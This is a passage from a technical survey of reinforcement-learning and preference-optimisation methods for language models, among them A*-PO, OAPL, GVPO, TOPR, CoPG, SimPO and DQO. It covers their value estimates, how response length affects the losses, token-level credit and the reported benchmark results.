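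The mean reward looks almost the same, but it leaves out the average log-ratio $\bar\ell$, so it does not adjust as the policy changes. For responses drawn from the reference policy, it underestimates $V$. The log-sum-exp estimate is correct for an infinitely large group, but in a small group it is skewed by including each response's own reward. In the problem with three responses worth 2.5, 2 and 1, with a uniform reference and $\beta=0.5$, the soft value is 2.125. In groups of two, the estimate averages 2.33 when the response being scored is the best one and 1.63 when it is the worst. This shrinks the apparent advantage of good responses over bad ones.

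The table gives the probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses at the minimum of each loss, with data drawn from the reference policy.

| Substitute for V | Groups of two | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.52, 0.34, 0.14 | 0.62, 0.32, 0.06 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.54, 0.36, 0.10 | 0.705, 0.26, 0.035 |
| Mean regularised reward | 0.705, 0.26, 0.035 | 0.705, 0.26, 0.035 |

GVPO's substitute is clearly the best on the numbers in the table, and it needs no extra computation. But those numbers are for the exact minimum, and most published experiments use such small values of $\beta$ that training never gets near it.

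### A*-PO

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces A*-PO, an algorithm that estimates $V$ before training starts. This is possible because $V$ is an average over the responses of the reference policy, which stays fixed. A*-PO first samples eight responses to every prompt from the reference policy and computes the log-sum-exp estimate. It then trains on the squared loss above, using a single new response per prompt from the current policy.

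A*-PO uses a regularisation strength of $\beta_V=0.5$ to estimate $V$ and $\beta=0.001$ in the loss. Because these values differ, $\hat V$ does not estimate the soft value of the problem that the loss is supposed to solve. Sampling responses from the current policy limits the effect of this mismatch. At the first gradient step on each batch, $\hat V$ is an ordinary baseline, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero whatever its value.

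A better estimate still helps, presumably by reducing noise. When Brantley and colleagues raised the number of reference samples from 1 to 32, training reward rose almost steadily, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, levelled off at around eight samples. Results also improved as $\beta_V$ fell from infinity, where the estimate is the mean reward, until it reached 1/8. They suggest that the estimate becomes too optimistic below that value. As $\beta_V$ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the best reward in the sample, which the model may be unable to achieve reliably.

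The estimate is weak on prompts that the reference policy almost never solves. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, all eight samples fail with a probability of 66%, which makes the estimate exactly zero. Brantley and colleagues' main theorem, which bounds how far the average learned policy falls short of $\pi^*$, assumes some minimum success rate on every prompt but requires no special exploration strategy. They also tried discarding the prompts on which every reference sample failed. With eight samples, this shortened training by 28% and gave the highest MATH500 accuracy in that comparison.

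The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH. These are the results for seven billion parameters:

| Method | Training time (hours) | KL from the reference | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 0.124 | 74.6 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

The accuracy advantage did not appear on the smaller models, where A*-PO scored slightly below GRPO (at 1.5 billion parameters) or REBEL (at 3 billion). A*-PO still took less time on these models, partly because it generated one response per prompt during training, while GRPO and REBEL generated two. In a test with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90. A*-PO and PPO had nearly the same average accuracy on four sets of competition problems (21.6% and 21.5%), but PPO solved more of the problems at least once in 32 attempts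 (55.0% against 50.8%).

### OAPL

A*-PO still needs fresh responses. Ritter and colleagues, two of whom also worked on A*-PO, took its loss and dropped that requirement. In their method, optimal advantage-based policy optimisation with lagged inference policy (OAPL), the inference engine's policy serves as the reference. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Copy the trainer's parameters to the inference engine.
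2. Let the engine generate groups of responses and store them with their rewards and the engine's own log-probabilities.
3. Meanwhile, train on the stored groups with the squared loss, estimating $V$ from each group.
4. After $L$ updates, empty the store and copy the parameters again.

The arithmetic mismatch between engine and trainer needs no correction, because the log-ratio directly compares the trainer's probability for the text with the engine's probability when it generated that text. Emptying the store ensures that every estimate of $V$ comes from a single policy. If a step takes the policy too far from the engine's, the gradient of the squared penalty pulls it back at the next step, which clipping does not do.

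Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with $L=50$. Their GRPO baseline included importance sampling and used responses at most one iteration old. OAPL was more accurate on all three benchmarks with one, five or ten attempts per problem. Its responses also stayed varied, while GRPO's entropy (a measure of variety) collapsed. OAPL still trained stably at $L=100$. These results are good evidence that training can work with old data, but the two runs differed in both the loss and how often they synchronised, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Ritter and colleagues also searched over four combinations of $\beta_V$ and $\beta$ for OAPL and report no comparable search for GRPO.

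The code-generation experiment went much further off-policy. Starting from a 14-billion-parameter model, Ritter and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, removed prompts with no correct response, and trained on the rest for about 400 updates without synchronising. They then generated new responses to 4,000 prompts and trained for four more passes. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that other developers had trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. The comparison favours OAPL because Ritter and colleagues report the best of four checkpoints, and because they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6% and used the lower figure they measured.

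### Why OAPL needs the wrong temperature

Unlike A*-PO, OAPL trains on outdated responses, so the value of $\hat V$ affects which policy training leads to. Yet Ritter and colleagues set $\beta_V=1$ and $\beta=0.001$, a thousandfold mismatch that the derivation does not justify. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* that OAPL works because of this departure from its theory.

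Their analysis starts from the policy that minimises the squared loss when the advantage $A=r-\hat V$ is fixed and the responses come from the reference. With $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this policy satisfies

$$\log\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta},$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities add to one. It is the equation for DRO with a wrong $V$, in the special case where the data come from the reference policy. If $\hat V$ is too low, $\tau$ is positive and the term $\tau\rho$ holds back the responses whose probability would rise most. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism. If $\hat V$ is too high, $\tau$ is negative, the same responses rise further than $\exp(A/\beta)$, and small errors in the advantage have large effects. They prove that the log-sum-exp estimate from a finite group, with $\beta_V=\beta$, always lands on the negative side or at best on the boundary.

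They call negative $\tau$ "aggressive", but the term only compares the policy with $\exp(A/\beta)$ for the same advantages. Small groups shrink those advantages, so an "aggressive" policy can still be closer to the reference than $\pi^*$ is. This happens in the three-response problem with groups of two, where $\tau$ is about −0.09.

The danger is easier to see in an example with rewards of 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.001$. The table shows the weight $r-\hat V$ that each response receives at the first update when half the responses in the group are correct.

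| Estimate of V | Value | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp with β_V = 0.001 | 0.9993 | +0.0007 | −0.9993 |
| Log-sum-exp with β_V = 1 (OAPL's setting) | 0.620 | +0.380 | −0.620 |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean reward minus β | 0.499 | +0.501 | −0.499 |

In the first row, which follows the theory, nearly all of the update lowers the probability of wrong answers. Nothing directs the freed probability to the correct answers, so in a language model it can go to any of the countless responses outside the group. Raising $\beta_V$ moves the estimate towards the mean reward and restores the balance between raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones.

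Sakhi and colleagues propose the rule in the last row, which subtracts $\beta$ from the mean reward. This guarantees $\tau\ge1$ and removes the need for a separate $\beta_V$, but the minimiser is deliberately not $\pi^*$. In the three-response problem with very large groups, the minimiser gives the best response a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.705.

They tested the rule on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with groups of four. Training was stable at all three values of $\beta$ they tried, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and with responses up to 256 updates old. With OAPL, the model lost variety and accuracy at small $\beta$, and with older data its entropy either collapsed or grew erratically. However, this version of OAPL used one $\beta$ in both places. The experiment therefore confirms that the derived formula is fragile, but it does not show that the rule improves on OAPL as Ritter and colleagues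 ran it.

### GVPO in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with five responses per prompt and $\beta=0.1$. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 52.0%, compared with 46.7% for GRPO. *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the paper, adds several newer methods to the comparison. The best of these, GSPO, reached 49.3%.

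GVPO's lead of more than five points over GRPO probably overstates the difference. In a repeat of the comparison with ten random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GVPO led by 1.2 points on average, and its lead on each benchmark was between about 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. GVPO also did better than GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and by larger margins on Reasoning Gym, a collection of over 100 kinds of puzzle and problem.

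In one test, they replaced some of the eight responses in each group with responses from earlier in training. They tried several proportions, and accuracy on MATH500 hardly changed. Reusing a quarter of the responses means generating a quarter fewer, but the test used a small model and a single benchmark, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

Another test removed terms from the penalty. The variance of the log-ratios contains the variance of $\log\pi$ and its covariance with $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Removing either one alone produced incoherent text and an accuracy of zero on every benchmark. Removing both was less harmful, with 73.0% on MATH500 compared with 83.8% for the full loss, although training eventually diverged. The failures from removing one term follow from the algebra. Without the covariance, the penalty pulls all sampled responses towards equal probability, including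 ones that are very unlikely under the reference model. Without the variance, the covariance rewards raising the probability of responses that are already likely under the reference model, with no limit on the increase.

### Resetting the reference

GVPO and OAPL both use a recent copy of the policy as the reference and replace it as training goes on. Replacing the reference changes what the methods optimise, as it does in REBEL. After $n$ stages, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(n\,r/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy.

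*GVPO++* states as a theorem that $n$ resets at strength $\beta$ solve the original problem with strength $\beta/n$. At $\beta=0.1$, a run with 70 resets has the same target as one with a fixed reference and $\beta\approx0.0014$. The theorem assumes that every stage reaches its exact minimum, but with a few gradient steps per stage the policy moves much less.

With resets, $\beta$ therefore acts as a step size, and nothing keeps the final model close to the original. Ritter and colleagues accept this because they only want the policy with the highest reward. That is reasonable when a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model, resetting removes the protection of the original penalty.

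The loss of variety can be less severe when rewards are 0 or 1, because every correct answer then receives the same factor. The formula changes the total probability of correct answers but not their proportions. If the starting model solves a problem by two methods, one three times as often as the other, the exact solution preserves that ratio after any number of resets. With a graded reward, one response eventually ends up with all the probability. In practice, the sampled groups are small and may miss the rarer method, so some variety can disappear even with rewards of 0 and 1.

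Resetting the reference also changes $V$, because $V$ is an average over the reference policy's responses. A developer who resets the reference in A*-PO would therefore have to repeat the initial sampling. OAPL and GVPO compute a substitute for $V$ from each group of responses, which is one reason they combine easily with resets.

### Changing the weights instead

Other methods keep the off-policy policy gradient, drop the KL penalty, and limit the harm from old data by adjusting how much each response counts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why an adjustment is needed. Suppose correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and the model is trained with REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward by $\nabla\log\pi$. On-policy, a wrong answer that has become unlikely seldom appears in the data, so the update rarely lowers its probability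 further. A stored wrong answer appears just as often however unlikely it becomes. Each time, the update lowers its log-probability further, and because log-probability has no lower limit, the model's outputs eventually degenerate.

Le Roux and colleagues show that, on data from $\mu$, subtracting a baseline $b$ is equivalent to adding a term $-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss. A negative baseline therefore pulls the policy towards $\mu$, and a positive one pushes it away.

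Asymmetric REINFORCE lowers the baseline so that correct answers count for more than wrong ones. Ritter and colleagues describe it as biasing the objective in return for a guarantee of improvement. A small calculation shows why a low baseline is safer. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, and the stored responses to a prompt are 30% one correct answer, 10% another correct answer and 60% a wrong one. The average reward is 0.4. With one logit per response, repeated updates lead to these policies:

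| Baseline | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training with a baseline of zero amounts to imitating the correct responses. Raising the baseline also makes use of the incorrect responses, but it exaggerates the differences between correct answers until only the most common one remains. With a baseline between 0.5 and 1, the rare correct answer can remain instead, but only if the starting policy already gives it a higher probability than the common one.

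Le Roux and colleagues prefer to change the weights on wrong answers. Their method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), follows

$$\sum_{y:\,r>0}\mu(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{y:\,r<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},1\Big)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Correct responses always have full weight, as in supervised training. Wrong responses are weighted by an importance ratio capped at one, so a wrong answer that is now a tenth as likely as when it was generated has a tenth of the weight. Because the probability under $\mu$ is required only for wrong responses, correct ones could come from any source, including people.

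The argument behind CoPG allows only one baseline, the soft value $V$, but it relies on different conditions from TOPR. CoPG has a KL penalty and no importance weights, so by Cao, Yuan and Xie's theorem its baseline has to equal $V$ at the optimum. In TOPR, the weights on wrong answers approach zero as the policy's probability of producing those answers does. With rewards of ±1, one resting point is the data distribution restricted to correct answers, and it stays a resting point under any baseline between −1 and 1. The baseline then affects how training gets there, but not where that resting point lies. If the reference policy generated the data, CoPG's optimum approaches the same point as $\beta$ approaches zero. This no longer holds for rewards with more than two levels.

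Although the baseline leaves this resting point alone, it had a large effect on results. Le Roux and colleagues measure it by the effective share of positive examples, which is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)(1+b)}$$

if a fraction $p$ of the responses are correct. Setting $b$ to the average reward, the usual choice, always gives exactly one half. Accuracy was highest when the share was between 10% and 20%, on both GSM8K and MATH, so the best baseline was well above the average reward. Asymmetric REINFORCE moves it in the opposite direction. The difference makes sense, because TOPR's shrinking weights already prevent wrong answers from dominating, and it can therefore afford to learn more from them.

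The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own GSM8K solutions, in a single pass and without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed into mostly invalid answers. PPO stopped improving early because its clipping soon excluded most of the data. DPO did better but still fell well short of TOPR. Full importance sampling was as accurate as TOPR under the default settings and failed only when the researchers increased the share of wrong answers to 60% and relaxed the limit on gradient size. Truncating the ratios therefore mainly protects against failure under harsher conditions. The researchers did not compare TOPR with CoPG, because they considered CoPG similar to DPO and IPO on account of its baseline.

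### Use in larger systems

Cohere trained *Command A*, a model with 111 billion parameters, on both fresh and stored data. The company first used reinforcement learning to train six specialist models, for areas such as code, safety and mathematics, and averaged their parameters. To improve the merged model's writing style, it then used supervised training on the best of several sampled responses. Finally, it alternated between an offline preference method and online reinforcement learning (which it calls "ping-pong") until human preference scores no longer improved.

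Whenever they had a reward function, online or offline, they used CoPG in a version for groups of $k$ responses:

$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i>j}\big(R_i-R_j\big)^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the regularised reward. The loss permits a mixture of new responses and a store of old ones, but they mostly used it either fully offline or fully on-policy. In the on-policy case it is equivalent to RLOO, so the online stages did not depend on CoPG's ability to handle old data. The offline stages did. For preference data without scores, the developers considered SLiC, DPO, IPO and a method of their own, self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO). SRPO trains one policy to improve on another's answers and the other to leave nothing to improve. Its optimum, unlike IPO's, does not depend on which responses happened to be in the dataset.

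A more recent example is *KARL* (2026), a report on training agents that search for and use knowledge. Its developers used OAPL and generated data in large batches, which they reused for several updates. They also reused the same batches in separate training runs to compare hyperparameters without generating new data for each setting. They report stable training of large mixture-of-experts models, which are especially sensitive to mismatches because a small numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network. They did not need to add importance weights, delete data that were too far off-policy, or record the choice of sub-network during generation and replay it in the trainer, which are measures other developers have used when training such models with GRPO.

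## Response length and token-level credit

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In a DPO or CoPG update, a 400-token answer therefore contributes four times as many terms as a 100-token answer, regardless of which is better. Every token in an answer also gets the same weight, even if a single mistaken step made the answer wrong.

### How length enters the loss

Suppose a preferred answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the reference policy has a 1% chance of ending its response at each position. If the policy halves that chance to 0.5% and changes nothing else, its average response grows from about 100 tokens to 200. The log-probability of each ordinary token rises by about 0.005, and that of the end-of-response token falls by 0.693.

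| | Preferred, 400 tokens | Rejected, 100 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | +2.02 | +0.50 | 1.51 |
| End marker | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | 1.32 | −0.19 | 1.51 |
| Log-ratio per token | 0.0033 | −0.0019 | 0.0052 |

The margin has grown by 1.51 and the DPO loss has fallen, although the policy has learned nothing about the content of either answer. If the rejected answer had been the longer one, the same change would have raised the loss. DPO therefore encourages verbosity when preferred answers tend to be longer, as they often are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people and reward models favour longer responses even when quality is equal.

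Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its response weakens this incentive but does not remove it. The last row's difference becomes 1.30 after multiplying by the pair's average length to put it on the same scale, only 14% less than 1.51. Averaging would cancel a change that was equal for every token, but the end marker is a larger share of a short response, so making it less likely still lowers the short response's average log-ratio more.

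### The averaging operator

Supervised training usually averages its loss over the tokens of a response, while preference losses use the sum. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, wanted to average in both cases without giving up DPO's derivation. They define an operator $F$ that replaces a response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

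$$F\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}}{Z_F(x)},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $Z_F$ makes the result sum to one. A second operator, $T_R$, multiplies a policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and normalises. The usual optimum is $T_R\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Theirs averages the reference first, then finds the optimum, then undoes the averaging:

$$\tilde\pi=F^{-1}\,T_R\,F\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

Applying $F$ to both sides gives $F\tilde\pi=T_R F\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives

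$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ collects the normalising terms and cancels between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is the ordinary preference loss with each log-ratio divided by its length:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[f\left(\frac{\beta\,\ell_w}{|y_w|}-\frac{\beta\,\ell_l}{|y_l|}\right)\right].$$

With the logistic function for $f$, this is length-normalised DPO.

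By construction, $F\tilde\pi$ solves a KL-regularised problem with $F\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference. That is an odd thing to stay close to. For long responses, the exponent $1/|y|$ flattens the differences in probability so much that $F\pi_{\text{ref}}$ spreads most of its mass over the longest possible strings, simply because there are so many of them. Solving for $\tilde\pi$ itself is more informative:

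$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,(r(x,y)-c(x))}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the exact solution of the original problem, with the original reference, for a reward of $|y|(r-c)$. Longer responses therefore gain more when they score above $c$ and lose more when they score below it. The three-response problem shows this at $\beta=5$, which for ten-token responses is equivalent to the usual 0.5.

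| Lengths of best, middle and worst | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.705 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 20, 10, 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
| 10, 20, 10 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.037 |

So "length-invariant", the term that Grinsztajn and colleagues use, describes the scale of the loss better than it describes the optimal policy.

They tested the change on TL;DR with Llama 2 7B, much as Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG. The best $\beta$ was 30 times as high with averaging (3 instead of 0.1 for DPO, and 0.3 instead of 0.01 for IPO), as one might expect, since averaging divides by the length of a short summary. The averaged losses raised the reward more slowly, reached a higher peak and then settled at about the same level as the ordinary ones. Models trained with them wrote shorter summaries at first but longer ones by the end of the second pass over the data, when some summaries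 trailed off into endless punctuation. All four methods showed this reward hacking, the averaged versions more than the ordinary ones.

Over the first one and a half passes, before the hacking began, the averaged losses achieved higher rewards at a given response length. This improves the trade-off between reward and length on one task, but only if training stops in time. The scores also came from the same reward model that ranked the training data.

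### SimPO and the missing reference

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference policy and asks the winner to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that training should use the quantity that guides generation, which is average log-probability without a reference model. After DPO training, the winner had a higher average log-probability than the loser in only about half of their training pairs. Dropping the reference model also cut running time by about 20% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

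In theory, SimPO is most closely related to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for the variety of its responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, start from expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, which is the KL-regularised solution with a uniform reference. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives a logistic loss on $\alpha(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x))$. This derivation does not produce SimPO's division by length or its margin, which Çağatan and Akgün describe as practical additions.

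The margin also changes which rewards best fit the data. If 80% of people prefer one response, the best-fitting gap between the two implicit rewards is 1.39 without a margin and 2.15 with $\gamma=1$.

The table compares these losses with R-DPO, a variant of DPO that adds a term for the difference in length. The entries in the last column hold if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited.

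| Method | Argument of −log σ | Problem that the optimum solves |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) | Reward r with a KL penalty |
| R-DPO | β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) + α(\|y_w\| − \|y_l\|) | Reward r − α\|y\| with a KL penalty |
| Length-normalised DPO | β(ℓ_w/\|y_w\| − ℓ_l/\|y_l\|) | Reward \|y\|(r − c) with a KL penalty |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | β(log π(y_w)/\|y_w\| − log π(y_l)/\|y_l\|) | Reward \|y\|(r − c) with an entropy bonus |

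R-DPO has the most transparent link to the original problem, since it simply charges $\alpha$ for each token.

Without a reference, normalisation is essential. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models.

| Method | From a base model (%) | From an instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
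| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO without length normalisation produced long, repetitive text. In DPO, the reference model partly corrects for length, because a long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference, and much of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor guide to verbosity.

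SimPO's divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small in these experiments, although its loss doesn't penalise divergence. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate and varied data, and acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Çağatan and Akgün found that this protection against degeneration disappears when the policy generates its own training data. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR with RLOO, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, every model over-optimised the reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve on its starting point even at a twentieth of that rate, while KL-regularised training worked at the full rate. These were single runs, but they suggest that a fixed dataset helps limit divergence, as the reference model does in DPO.

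### Side effects of correcting for length

Correcting for length can also push a model towards answers that are too short. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that length normalisation creates this problem. They conjecture that for many coherent responses, the average log-probability per token rises with length, and they observed this trend with Mistral and Llama models on UltraFeedback. If so, a model trained to lower the average log-probability of bad responses can reduce its loss by making them shorter, without learning what is wrong with them.

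Their remedy penalises the probability of the end marker in proportion to how far a response falls short of the longest one for the same prompt:

$$\lambda\sum_y P(\text{end at }|y|)\,\max(0,\,L_{\max}-|y|).$$

REFA combines its regulariser with a loss that compares a group of good responses with a group of bad ones. Increasing $\lambda$ lengthened the model's responses, and a moderate value gave the best win rates. On a base Llama 3 8B model, the basic version of REFA reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 25.6%, against 22.0% for SimPO. REFA also learns from more responses per prompt than SimPO does, so the regulariser may account for only part of the difference.

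The trend in log-probability is plausible, but the argument that it leads to truncation is weaker. A stored bad response has a fixed length, and the loss lowers the probability of its end marker along with its other tokens, which directly discourages the model from stopping there. Truncation would have to come from how the model generalises, or from repeated rounds of training on its own responses.

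In reinforcement learning, dividing by length can make responses shorter or longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives each token more weight in a short response than in a long one. This favours short responses among correct answers but penalises them most among wrong answers, so a model that often fails learns to write more. The two effects roughly balance in GRPO but matter more in GSPO, which clips whole responses.

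Fixes for DPO's effect on length have had mixed results on real preferences. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested two of them on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. R-DPO removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but left the policy preferring the shorter response in pairs where length differed. SamPO, from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), computes the margin from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in each response, but it produced longer responses than DPO on MultiPref. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the automated judge ranked the methods in order of length, so its scores cannot show whether shorter answers lost anything of value.

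### The log-ratio of a single token

Averaging still treats all tokens in a response alike. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the optimal policy does not. As in path consistency learning, the text so far is the state $s$. Adding token $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, and the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s),$$

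where $V(s)$ is the soft value of continuing from $s$. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, or how much choosing it improved the prospects. If the only reward comes at the end, a token's log-ratio measures the change in soft value that it caused. Adding up these changes over a response gives $r-V(x)$, the equation for the whole response.

For example, in the three-response problem, suppose the best and middle responses begin with the same token and then diverge, while the worst begins with a different one. The soft value is 2.125 at the prompt and 2.310 after the shared token.

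| Response | Advantage of the first token | Advantage of the rest | Sum, equal to β × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.185 | +0.190 | +0.375 |
| Middle | +0.185 | −0.310 | −0.125 |
| Worst | −1.125 | 0 | −1.125 |

The middle response becomes less likely overall, but its first token becomes more likely, because it keeps the best response within reach.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any pattern of token-level rewards this way, up to changes that leave preferences and the optimal policy the same. The proof does not show that DPO learns the right credit from a finite set of whole-response comparisons, and the direct evidence that it does is a single example. The researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The token log-ratios of a DPO-trained Pythia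 model changed mainly at these two errors.

They also tested the theory's prediction that searching for likely text under a DPO policy amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary decoding. Keeping more brought back the length problem, making the summaries far longer and worse. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) builds on the same interpretation, using a DPO model's log-ratios to estimate each token's reward.

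### Direct Q-function Optimization

DRO fits one value per prompt and one squared error per response, so it has nowhere to put the information that a solution went wrong at its fifth step. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), the method that Ji and colleagues compared with DRO, applies the consistency equation at every token. With $s_h$ for the text before token $h$, $r_h$ for the reward for adding it and $\ell_h$ for its log-ratio, the basic loss is

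$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_h+V(s_{h+1})-V(s_h)-\beta\ell_h\big)^2\Big],$$

where $V$ is zero at the end of the response. If the whole response counts as one action, this is DRO's loss.

An untrained value network makes $V(s_{h+1})$ a poor target. Ji and colleagues therefore blend it with the rewards and log-ratios that follow in the recorded response, using a parameter $\lambda$. The best setting was $\lambda=1$, which relies on the recorded response alone:

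$$\Big(\sum_{i\ge h}(r_i-\beta\ell_i)-V(s_h)\Big)^2.$$

This is DRO's error with the text up to the current position treated as the prompt. The policy update at each position changes only the log-probability of the next token. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 cut Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 60.2%.

The final method also weights each response by its importance ratio relative to the reference, capped at about 2.72. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, except for AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, where accuracy is averaged over 30 samples per problem.

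| Model and test | Rejection sampling | DPO | DRO | DQO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, GSM8K | 53.6 | 63.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 1.1, MATH | 21.7 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 82.0 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 71.4 | 68.2 | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 17.0 | 25.3 |

DQO's lead over DRO is largest on the Qwen model's long solutions to hard problems, where one would expect token-level credit to matter most. But the importance weights could explain the lead equally well. Without them in the policy loss, DQO scored below 59% on GSM8K with Gemma, worse than DRO.

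Step-by-step rewards, the feature that motivated the method, added little. Ji and colleagues split failed solutions into segments and sampled 20 continuations from each point. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, the segments up to that point earned a small reward. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH, about as much as results varied between sampling seeds. These rewards also change the problem being solved, since a wrong solution now earns partial credit.

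### Soft Policy Optimization

DQO needs a value network that can judge unfinished text. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, get those values from the policy itself. They estimate the soft value of each prompt once, from 800 responses by the reference policy, and add up log-ratios from there:

$$Q_t=\hat V(x)+\beta\sum_{i\le t}\ell_i.$$

They prove that these values are consistent with one another at every token, whatever the policy. Path consistency learning has to train for this property, but here only the last value can be wrong, since it should equal the reward. The simplest loss is therefore $(Q_T-r)^2$, which is DRO's squared error with a fixed estimate of $V$. Their main experiments use a cross-entropy version. With rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure, it compares $p=e^{Q_T/\beta}$ with the target $q=e^{r/\beta}$:

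$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Clipping keeps $p$ below one. With $\beta$ set to about 0.087, the target is 1 for a correct program and 0.00001 for a wrong one. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy makes every correct solution about 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

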